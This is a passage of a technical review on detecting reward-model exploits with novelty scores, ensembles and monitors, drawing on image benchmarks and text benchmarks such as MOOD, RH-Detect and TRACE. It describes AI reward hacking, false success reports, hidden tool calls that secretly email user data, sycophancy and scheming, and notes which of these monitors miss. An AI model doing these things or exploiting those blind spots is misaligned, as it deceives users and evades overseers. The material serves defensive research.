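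*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods: several small output networks on one embedding, several LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off features and measures how much the reward changes. Methods ranked higher if they were confident when they picked the preferred response and not when they picked the other. No method was best in every setting, and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The small output networks and the Bayesian layer did much better on a base already trained as a reward model, while adapters and dropout had the advantage on a general language model.

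To keep the members different, *RewardUQ* penalizes each one for moving far from its random starting weights. This preserves random differences in how the members respond to features that don't affect the preference labels, so an unusual value of such a feature can produce disagreement, but only if the embedding still contains that feature. The comparison used standard preference pairs and no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method would best detect a policy's exploits.

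### Using disagreement and checking independence

Disagreement is most useful for catching responses that exploit the quirks of one reward model, and high disagreement is more informative than low disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues took two reward models trained with different seeds and measured how the difference between their scores correlated with quality, as judged by a larger model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary SFT responses, so the difference was almost useless for predicting quality there. It was −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to find large differences. That policy also searched for responses that the second model scored low, which probably accounts for part of the correlation. Developers could reasonably send responses with unusually high disagreement to reviewers, but they shouldn't treat low disagreement as evidence that a score is right.

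Before relying on an ensemble, they can use response pairs that people have judged to measure how independent its members' errors are. They record which pairs each member ranks wrongly, calculate the average correlation between the members' errors, and put it into the formula above. In Kohli's tests, about 200 examples gave a stable estimate. Kohli advises caution if the result is less than half the number of members, which for five members means an average correlation above 0.25.

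The judgments used for this check also contain errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if developers use one stronger model in place of people, random errors in its judgments look like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. Developers can avoid this by using two quality checks with independent errors, such as an exact test of a math answer and a separate human rating.

The average correlation between members' errors can be low even when one exploit fools every member. Suppose all five members misjudge padded answers, which make up 1% of the test data, and each independently misjudges 20% of the other answers. The correlation is only 0.04, and the ensemble appears equivalent to 4.3 independent members. If the policy then learns to pad half of its answers, the correlation on its outputs rises to 0.67 and the ensemble is equivalent to 1.4 independent members. Developers therefore need to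 repeat the check on fresh judgments of the current policy's outputs, including high-scoring ones on which the members agree.

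## Testing a detector on near shifts: what image benchmarks show

A detector's test result depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the tester picks. Many of the image tests so far compared photographs with house numbers, which differ even in simple texture statistics. A padded answer or an invented citation is a smaller shift, more like showing a new breed of dog to a classifier trained on a hundred breeds. Image researchers have studied such near shifts for years and have found several ways a test can mislead.

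### Why a new breed is harder than a house number

A photograph of a house number differs from one of an animal in color, texture and shape, so almost any feature a classifier has learned will have a different value. But a new breed of dog may differ from the known breeds only in features that the classifier has lost through feature collapse.

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) trained a classifier that breaks an image into parts and labels each part. For 67.9% of images in a far dataset, the labels formed a combination that never occurred in the training images. Near-shift images more often produced combinations seen in training, because their parts resemble those of known objects.

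The same problem occurs with food. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested detectors on 64 kinds of object missing from ImageNet-1K, the standard set of 1,000 classes. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Their best detector missed 84% of donuts, which the classifier confused with bagels, and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese, which it confused with carbonara.

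### How averages hid the difference

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, including many animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-10 has ten other classes from the same source of images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that the best published AUROC at the time for detecting CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-100 as the reference data, was about 0.85. Several methods scored close to 0.99 at detecting images of house numbers.

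*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on the same datasets and reported near and far shifts separately. For ImageNet-1K, it used two near datasets and three far ones. The table compares some of its AUROCs with newer ones from *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which supplements existing scores with a signal from a subspace of the classifier's features.

| Score | Classifier | Year | Near shifts | Far shifts |
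|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Highest class probability | ConvNeXt-B | 2026 | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| GEN with the added signal | ConvNeXt-B | 2026 | 0.850 | 0.919 |

ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations before computing the score, beat the simplest score by 10.5 points on far shifts but only 2.2 on near ones. Averaged over all five datasets, the gain would have been 7 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-shift detection improved more slowly in part because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far shifts.

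The 2026 result is considerably better on near shifts, although the comparison with 2023 is rough because the classifiers differ. The detector still missed 52.6% of near-shift images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The gap between near and far shifts also remains wide on CIFAR-100. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scored 0.842 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.9997 on handwritten digits.

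Part of the gap between near and far shifts on ImageNet follows from how "near" was defined. Zhang and colleagues could not easily sort the ImageNet test sets by content, so they called a dataset near if detectors did badly on it. They sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, and there a detector could do better on near shifts than on far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data, the highest class probability scored 0.803 on near shifts and 0.778 on far ones. A tester therefore can't assume a detector will catch obvious changes just because it catches subtle ones.

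### Subtracting a background distance

Mahalanobis distance did especially badly on near shifts. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced this to feature directions that vary in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar images. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance:

RMD(z) = min over k of [ MD_k(z) − MD_0(z) ].

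Here MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of class k, computed with the within-class covariance. MD_0 is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the reference data, computed with their total covariance.

Suppose two classes have means of −3 and 3 in one feature direction, with a variance of 1 within each class. In each of 100 other directions, all inputs are drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first direction, an unfamiliar input halfway between the classes is at a squared distance of 9 from either mean, while familiar inputs average a squared distance of 1 from their own class mean. The other directions add about 100 to the squared distance of both kinds of input, with a standard deviation of about 14, so plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.66.

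The background distance includes the same contribution from those 100 directions, so the subtraction removes it exactly. In the first direction, the total variance is 10, and the unfamiliar input lies at the overall mean. Its relative distance is 9, while familiar inputs average about 0, so the relative distance separates unfamiliar from familiar inputs almost perfectly.

With CIFAR-100 as the reference data, relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.749 to 0.810. The two datasets differed mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the remaining directions had obscured that difference in the plain distance. There was no gain with a large pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where plain distance scored 0.944 and relative distance 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation.

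Plain distance can also get worse as the network trains. In a test on bacterial DNA, its AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531 between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, even though the classifier became more accurate. The AUROC of relative distance improved and then stayed stable.

The subtraction can hide some unusual inputs. If an input is 6 standard deviations from the mean in one of the 100 other directions, both distances rise by 36 and the relative score does not change. The method also needs classes. Treating all of a reward model's reference responses as one group makes the two distances identical, so the score is always zero. Developers would have to sort the responses into groups, such as types of task, or take the background from a broader collection of text, as in the earlier tests on summaries.

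### What large-scale pretraining adds

Fort and colleagues started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. After fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100, they used plain Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.96, so the earlier record of 0.85 is now of historical interest only. They also tried the task themselves and scored about 0.96. (Nobody had altered these images to fool the detector. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) shows that small changes to the pixels can do so.)

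Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between how much pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped with test classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and how much it helped with other classes. This counts against one possible explanation for the benefit, which is that the network learned to distinguish CIFAR-10's classes from others during pretraining, since ImageNet-21K includes airplanes, cats and trucks.

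A detector can also miss animals from a category that its network saw in pretraining. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a transformer that classified images into ImageNet-21K's categories recognized 92% of the Galápagos fur seals in the test. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. It missed 98% of the same seals, and its classifier often confused them with sea lions.

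The kind of pretraining matters too. Several networks pretrained on captions or other large collections were among the most accurate in the comparison but were surprisingly poor at detection. Fort and colleagues' result fell to 0.888 when they used a transformer pretrained without labels, although that transformer was also a less accurate classifier. Most likely, pretraining helps when it teaches a difference relevant to the test shift and later training preserves it. Pretraining need not include the exact classes in the test.

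### What outlier exposure adds

Outlier exposure supplies examples of unfamiliar data directly. During training, the classifier minimizes

classification loss on familiar images + α · (cross-entropy between its predictions and a uniform distribution on sample outliers).

With ten classes, the second term is lowest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%. The detector then flags images on which the classifier is unsure. The hope is that, if the outliers are varied enough, the classifier will also be unsure about other unfamiliar images.

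In Zhang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as the reference data, outlier exposure raised the near-shift AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883, the best of any method on that benchmark. The training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes absent from the test sets, but they resembled one of the two near datasets. On far shifts, outlier exposure scored 0.814, while relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.829 without outliers.

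*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar pattern with CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure helped detect most new kinds of object but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. The equivalent for a reward model would be judging good answers less accurately when they are written in an unusual style.

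The gains are largest when the outliers come from the test shift. Fort and colleagues added one labeled image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes to the training data, and the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.987. With ten images per class, it reached 0.995. Class names alone can also help. A CLIP detector given only CIFAR-100's class names had an AUROC of 0.695, and adding CIFAR-10's names raised it to 0.947.

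For a reward model, such gains would apply mainly to kinds of exploit that someone has already found.

### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Many benchmark scores were also wrong because images meant to be unfamiliar contained familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Share showing a familiar object |
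|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some whole categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happened to contain an ImageNet object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

Contamination penalizes better detectors when out-of-distribution test images contain objects from the training classes. One test image showed a flying fox with oranges, a training class, in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognized the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a detection. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, some miss rates fell by more than half, and results improved more for Mahalanobis distance than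 for the highest class probability.

SSB-hard is one of the two near datasets that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images scored like familiar ones, a detector that was perfect on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.584 · 1 + 0.416 · 0.5, or about 0.79. The best 2026 detector in the earlier table scored 0.813 on SSB-hard. The 0.79 estimate is uncertain by a point or two because it comes from a small sample, but further gains on this dataset may come partly from flagging familiar objects as unfamiliar. The same detector scored 0.886 on the other near dataset, NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built by checking all 5,879 images themselves.

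A test set can also differ from the reference data in ways unrelated to the new objects. To limit this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 images in the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from. They removed categories above or below a familiar class in the label hierarchy, and categories that people can hardly tell from a familiar class, as with violas and violins. On OpenImage-O, which has a different source, a version of ASH beat scoring images by their highest class probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it did 0.3 points worse than that baseline, and no newer detector beat the baseline by a full point.

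The newer detectors had apparently been responding to differences in style. Yang and colleagues tested this by counting sketches of familiar objects as familiar. Every detector then scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank sketches of known objects as more novel than photographs of new ones. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.307 and the highest class probability scored 0.464.

Dropping every doubtful case makes a test easier, however, because the closest shifts are the hardest to label. Yang and colleagues also removed all categories of living things, because the hierarchy labels them inconsistently, so their dataset can't be used to test how a detector handles a new breed of dog.

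### Building a fair test

A developer testing a detector alongside a reward model can start by preparing bad outputs at several distances from the reference data. From farthest to nearest, these might be a repeated token, a fluent answer to the wrong question, and a good answer with one real citation replaced by an invented one. Yang and colleagues measured distance with a separate network trained on other images, then calculated an AUROC for each of 100 groups of images at similar distances. The separate network matters because a detector that fails to represent a difference between two inputs would also underestimate the distance between them.

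People then need to check the examples by hand, because some supposedly bad answers will be acceptable and some reference answers will contain the fault being tested. The bad answers should match the reference answers in length, format and source, or the detector may succeed by recognizing which model wrote each answer. The test also needs acceptable answers in unfamiliar styles. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred and restyled images of familiar objects as familiar, the near-shift AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points.

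Results should be reported separately for each kind of output. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that one popular score beat the highest class probability on average only because it did better on easy classes, though not on hard ones. They also recommend simple pass-or-fail tests with artificial images. With a ConvNeXt classifier, Mahalanobis distance missed every plain black, white and gray image. Equivalent tests for text would include empty answers and strings of punctuation. Each category needs enough examples, however. NINCO has about 92 images per class, so a measured miss rate of 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

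The remaining rule is never to tune on the shift used for the test. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that holding back some examples of that shift is not enough. Lee and Kang trained a linear classifier on the features of several networks to separate CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar ones. It scored 0.945 when its training data included other images from the unfamiliar test dataset, but 0.747 when they withheld that dataset entirely. A detection score that used no unfamiliar images reached 0.808, so the training had made the detector worse on unfamiliar datasets it had not trained on.

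Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset didn't inflate the results, but tuning it on the test dataset inflated them by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The inflation from larger fits shrank as Lee and Kang added more unfamiliar datasets to the training data, but some remained even after they had added all the datasets they had. A developer who knows of several kinds of exploit can therefore withhold each kind in turn, tune on the others, and report the score on the one withheld.

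The bacterial DNA benchmark divides its classes by date of discovery. Bacteria discovered before 2011 are the familiar classes, those discovered from 2011 to 2016 are for tuning, and those discovered later are for testing. A developer could divide exploits in the same way, tuning on those from early checkpoints and testing on kinds that first appeared later.

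## Testing a detector on subtle reward exploits in text

Many reward exploits are near shifts. Flattery, padding, a confident tone and a false report of success all use ordinary language, and good answers often contain some praise, some repetition or a statement that a task is done. Detectors catch some of these exploits but miss others almost every time.

### Faults in otherwise ordinary text

In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant to create a playlist for the gym. The assistant calls the right function with the right songs, the function returns an error, and the assistant replies that the playlist is ready. The same reply would have been correct if the function had succeeded, so a score based only on the reply's wording or topic would be the same in both cases. To detect the false reply, a detector's score has to depend on whether the reply agrees with the error message just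 before it.

In another conversation, a user asks whether they can install spark plugs without checking their calibration. The assistant praises the user's insight and sharp mind and says to go ahead. The flattery runs through the whole answer, which gives a detector more to measure, but the bad advice is in plain language.

Both conversations come from a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). They cite earlier research in which training on users' feedback led models to flatter people and deceive them about failed function calls. A reward model trained on similar judgments might therefore score such answers highly. These faults are subtler than the repetitive, evasive and off-topic responses in InfoRM's main tests.

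### An early test with translated text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to shift the inputs of a small reward model whose task was to pick the better of two English summaries. They translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence (the Bradley–Terry probability of its choice) and its accuracy.

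| Prompt | Responses | Pairs ranked correctly | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the responses hurt performance more than translating the prompt. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Overconfidence was therefore worst on small shifts. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the original preference still holds once most of the words are random, so the result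 for heavily altered responses is less informative.

For detection they adapted the energy score from image classifiers. It needs only the rewards of the two responses:

novelty = −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

At a threshold that passed 95% of the English pairs, this score missed about 71% of the pairs with translated responses. It is also poor at finding exploits, because higher rewards make a pair look more familiar. A pair with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 has a novelty of −1.81. If a policy learns to earn 2 more points on both responses, the novelty drops to −3.81, whether or not the responses have improved.

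These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current reward models are much larger and a change of language is not developers' main worry. But developers can easily check any reward model for overconfidence on near shifts if people have judged some slightly unusual pairs.

### A benchmark of withheld failures

A guard model is a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on kinds of failure not in that dataset.

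The restricted dataset has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from a public preference dataset. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model rated their actual harm. Those ratings determined whether each conversation was labeled safe or unsafe. Seven test sets contain failures absent from this data. The base models' pretraining data probably included similar text, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as unsafe mostly after pretraining.

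Feng and colleagues also used a language model to check the data for each failure's defining feature. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of the conversations it checked from each test set, and in 0.3% to 7.8% of conversations in the guard models' training data. They attribute most of the training-data matches to the language model's errors. Conversation lengths and reading levels overlapped enough that a detector could not succeed by measuring them.

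The basic detector was a guard model built from a pretrained language model. Feng and colleagues compared it with an ensemble and with two novelty scores:

- The ensemble had five guard models and used the highest of their scores.
- For perplexity, they fine-tuned a language model on the safe conversations and averaged over every token in the conversation being tested.
- For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's embedding at the last token, with the safe training conversations as reference data.

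They combined the scores as

guard score + λ · novelty score,

with the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This kept the unfamiliar failures out of the tuning. They then set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, which means that only about 22 conversations determined it.

### What the detectors caught

The table gives the recall of detectors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

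| Test set | Guard | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
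| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that the best combination raised average recall across all eight sets from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which every detector handled well. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

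With both novelty scores added, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an eight-set average of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. The size of the benefit depends on the threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by only about 1 point at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but by 12 points at 2%. The paper's comparison of thresholds also gives slightly lower figures at 1% than its main results (43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both scores), so a difference of a point or two between methods means little.

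None of the detectors in the table caught even 10% of the hidden tool calls, false reports or insecure code. In a hidden tool call, the assistant does what the user asked but also secretly does something else. In one example, it checks whether 17 is prime and, without mentioning it, emails the user's profile to someone. Feng and colleagues also prompted an instruction-tuned model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. This method caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any other. Its average was only 18.2% because it rated some harmless conversations very low and so needed a strict threshold.

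### Why the scores missed so much

Dilution made perplexity a weaker detector, as in the earlier example of the invented citation. Sycophantic answers contain many surprising tokens because their praise is extravagant. But when the assistant uses a mortgage calculator to order a pizza, only a few tokens are surprising, and averaging over the conversation hides them.

Feng and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a 32-billion-parameter guard model to their main directions of variation. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, so they looked familiar, and Mahalanobis distance added little to the guard score. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had collapsed distinctions its training did not require.

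Conversations with tool calls and code lay farther from the line. The distance score produced its largest relative gains on them, but from a baseline near zero. With this model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, compared with 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks. Code clearly differs from everyday conversation, so the near-total failure on it is harder to explain than the failure on flattery.

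Part of the explanation may be that the scores were added. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 4, and a piece of insecure code has a Mahalanobis distance of 90. The distance contributes 0.1 × 90 = 9 points. If the guard score is −6 because the code contains nothing like the harmful conversations in training, the total is 3 and the code isn't flagged. Flagging a conversation when either score is high would avoid this, but each score would then need a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%.

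The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. It also used the highest score rather than the spread of scores, so it did not directly test disagreement.

Pretrained embeddings did not help, although one might expect them to keep more distinctions. Adding Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained model's embeddings gave an average recall of 39% to 40%, compared with 44.8% for the guard model's last-token embeddings. Distance may have worked better after fine-tuning because fine-tuning reduced irrelevant variation, as in the tests on CIFAR-100.

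### From guard models to reward models

A guard model learns from conversations labeled safe or unsafe, while a reward model learns from comparisons between responses. But both are pretrained language models with a new output layer, and their training only requires the embedding to hold enough information to compute one number. The weaknesses of perplexity and feature distance in MOOD are therefore a good reason to test for the same weaknesses when these detectors are used with a reward model.

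The recall figures transfer less well to reward exploits, because much of MOOD's recall comes from the guard score, which already separates many harmful answers from safe ones. A reward model's score doesn't separate exploits from good answers in this way, since exploits score highly by definition. Feng and colleagues don't report how perplexity or Mahalanobis distance performs without the guard score, so a detector that relies on novelty alone could do considerably worse.

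The failures in MOOD are also not known to be reward exploits, because Feng and colleagues took them from existing datasets or generated them for the benchmark, without training a policy against a reward model. A developer could score MOOD's sycophantic answers and false reports with the reward model in use, keep those that score higher than an honest answer to the same prompt, and measure the detector's recall on them separately.

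### Counting the false alarms

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most of a detector's alarms can be false, because exploits may make up less than 1% of outputs. Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs, of which 500 are exploits, and the detector is the guard model with Mahalanobis distance. With a recall of 44.8%, it catches 224 exploits, but it also flags 1% of the 99,500 acceptable outputs, or 995 false alarms. About 18% of the alarms are genuine, so reviewers read five or six flagged outputs for each exploit they find.

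That calculation uses the average recall over all eight test sets. If all the exploits were false reports about tools, for which recall is 2.7%, reviewers would read about 1,000 outputs to find 13 or 14 exploits.

It also assumes that all acceptable outputs resemble the reference data. Feng and colleagues tested harmless novelty by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Suppose 5% of the policy's acceptable outputs (4,975) are as novel as these translations. The table shows what each detector would then produce.

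| Detector | Exploits caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 194 | 945 | 17% |
| Guard + perplexity | 216 | 1,488 | 13% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 224 | 5,841 | 3.7% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 harmless examples | 224 | 1,323 | 14% |

Compared with the guard model alone, Mahalanobis distance catches 30 more exploits but raises 4,896 more false alarms, or about 163 for each extra exploit. For the last row, Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, average recall stayed at 44.8%, and the number of additional false alarms for each extra exploit fell to about 13.

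Twenty examples were enough because the harmless outputs were all new in the same way. If a policy started writing dialogues, tables and equations as well as Swahili, the detector would need examples of each. Reviewers would have to confirm that the examples are harmless before adding them, because an exploit added by mistake would make similar exploits look familiar to the detector.

Better calibration of the threshold doesn't solve this problem. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues chose an alarm threshold by risk control, a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a set limit. This simple monitor was competitive with more elaborate ones based on sequential hypothesis tests. But the limit is guaranteed only for the kind of output used to calibrate the threshold. In MOOD, the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged nearly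 all the Swahili ones.

### Detectors built for known exploits

Developers who know what they are looking for can do much better. The simplest method is to describe reward hacking to a language model and ask it to judge each output. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive models this way on 5,021 responses from six datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. At one fixed threshold, the four stronger models with full results correctly classified 91% to 95% of the examples of padding and other style gaming, and nearly all of the examples in which a model had tampered with its own grading code.

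Some of these examples make the judge's task easier than it would be if the judge were used alongside a reward model. In School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the six datasets, each prompt states a measure that the response can exploit, such as the number of positive words in a recommendation letter. This tells the judge which kind of cheating to look for, whereas ordinary prompts don't mention the reward model's weaknesses.

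Long records of agents using tools were harder to classify. The four models with the best results across all six datasets had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 on the two datasets of these records, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 on the other four. One of the two was TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding sessions that software engineers had checked (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*). It covers 54 kinds of exploit, and 249 of the sessions are harmless.

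The best model in the paper's own test, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Macro F1 combines precision and recall, and gives harmless and exploitative sessions equal weight. Models were much better at spotting tampered tests than at spotting exploits that depended on context, such as misusing a tool or leaking information. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the session had accepted the result. This is a serious weakness for catching false reports of success, because a convincing false report is likely to satisfy the user too.

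Comparing sessions in a group helped most when the majority were harmless. A developer could therefore show a judge several answers from the current policy alongside some from the SFT model, so that an exploit still stands out even if the policy uses it often.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network to place an agent's sessions with similar outcomes close together, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's embeddings. On new tasks from the same dataset, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of exploits at a 5% false positive rate. They estimate that the classifier costs between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much per session as a language-model judge.

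The probe relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its own actions. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left only the commands and their output, AUROC fell to 0.621. A new network trained without the text reached 0.763 but caught only 23% of exploits at the same false positive rate. An agent that gave an innocent account of its actions might therefore evade the probe.

A probe's overall score also depends on the mix of exploits. The sessions came from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 exploits by agents told to look for ways to pass a test without solving the task. Hollow implementations, which pass the test without doing the work, appear in 2,243 of them. Only 80 involve weakening security while reporting compliance, so a probe could miss all 80 and still have a high overall score.

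Developers can also stress-test the reward model instead of classifying the output. They change a feature that should not matter, such as length or formatting, and measure how much the reward changes. Suppose a padded answer has a reward of 1.8, and an editor halves its length without removing any information. If the reward falls to 0.9, half of it came from the padding. This test gives direct evidence of an error in the reward model, which a novelty score cannot provide. However, developers have to think of the feature first and make sure the edit preserves the content.

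### Moving a trained detector to new exploits

A detector's high score on known exploits is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on reward hacks and one fine-tuned without any. The monitor is tested on models fine-tuned on mixtures of hacks and ordinary data. Because all the hacks come from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, this tests whether the monitor works on new models, but not whether it recognizes new kinds of exploit.

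In a harder test, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to detect reward hacking, leaving out one dataset at a time. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC on the omitted dataset from 0.859 to 0.895. AUROC improved on five of the six datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. The model also became much more confident in some of its errors, so its probabilities would have given a developer little warning.

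Detectors performed even worse when the response format changed between training and testing. A detector trained on free-form responses had an AUROC of 0.997 on other free-form responses, but 0.445 on multiple-choice answers. One trained on multiple-choice answers had an AUROC of 0.999 on other multiple-choice answers and 0.492 on free-form responses.

Of these detectors, the auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* is the closest to a reward model monitor, because it takes the reward model's embeddings as input. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similar rewards, the auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. This is encouraging because the rewards alone could not separate the two groups. But the genuine responses came from the preference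 dataset and the exploits came from a policy trained to find them, so the auditor may have relied partly on differences between the two sources.

The detector transferred well between some exploits. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse. AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these and cheating on coding tests, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the coding exploits themselves. Sycophancy and excessive length may share features in the reward model's embeddings that coding exploits lack.

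Training on more kinds of exploit might help a detector generalize. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding MOOD's failures to the guard model's training data. Training on hidden tool calls, one kind of tool deception, raised recall on false reports, the other kind, from 0.6% to 28.4%. To see whether variety itself helped, they trained a guard model on six of the failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six guard models, each trained on one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as caught by the six if any of them flagged it.

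| Failure left out | Any of six separate guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 90.7% | 88.5% |

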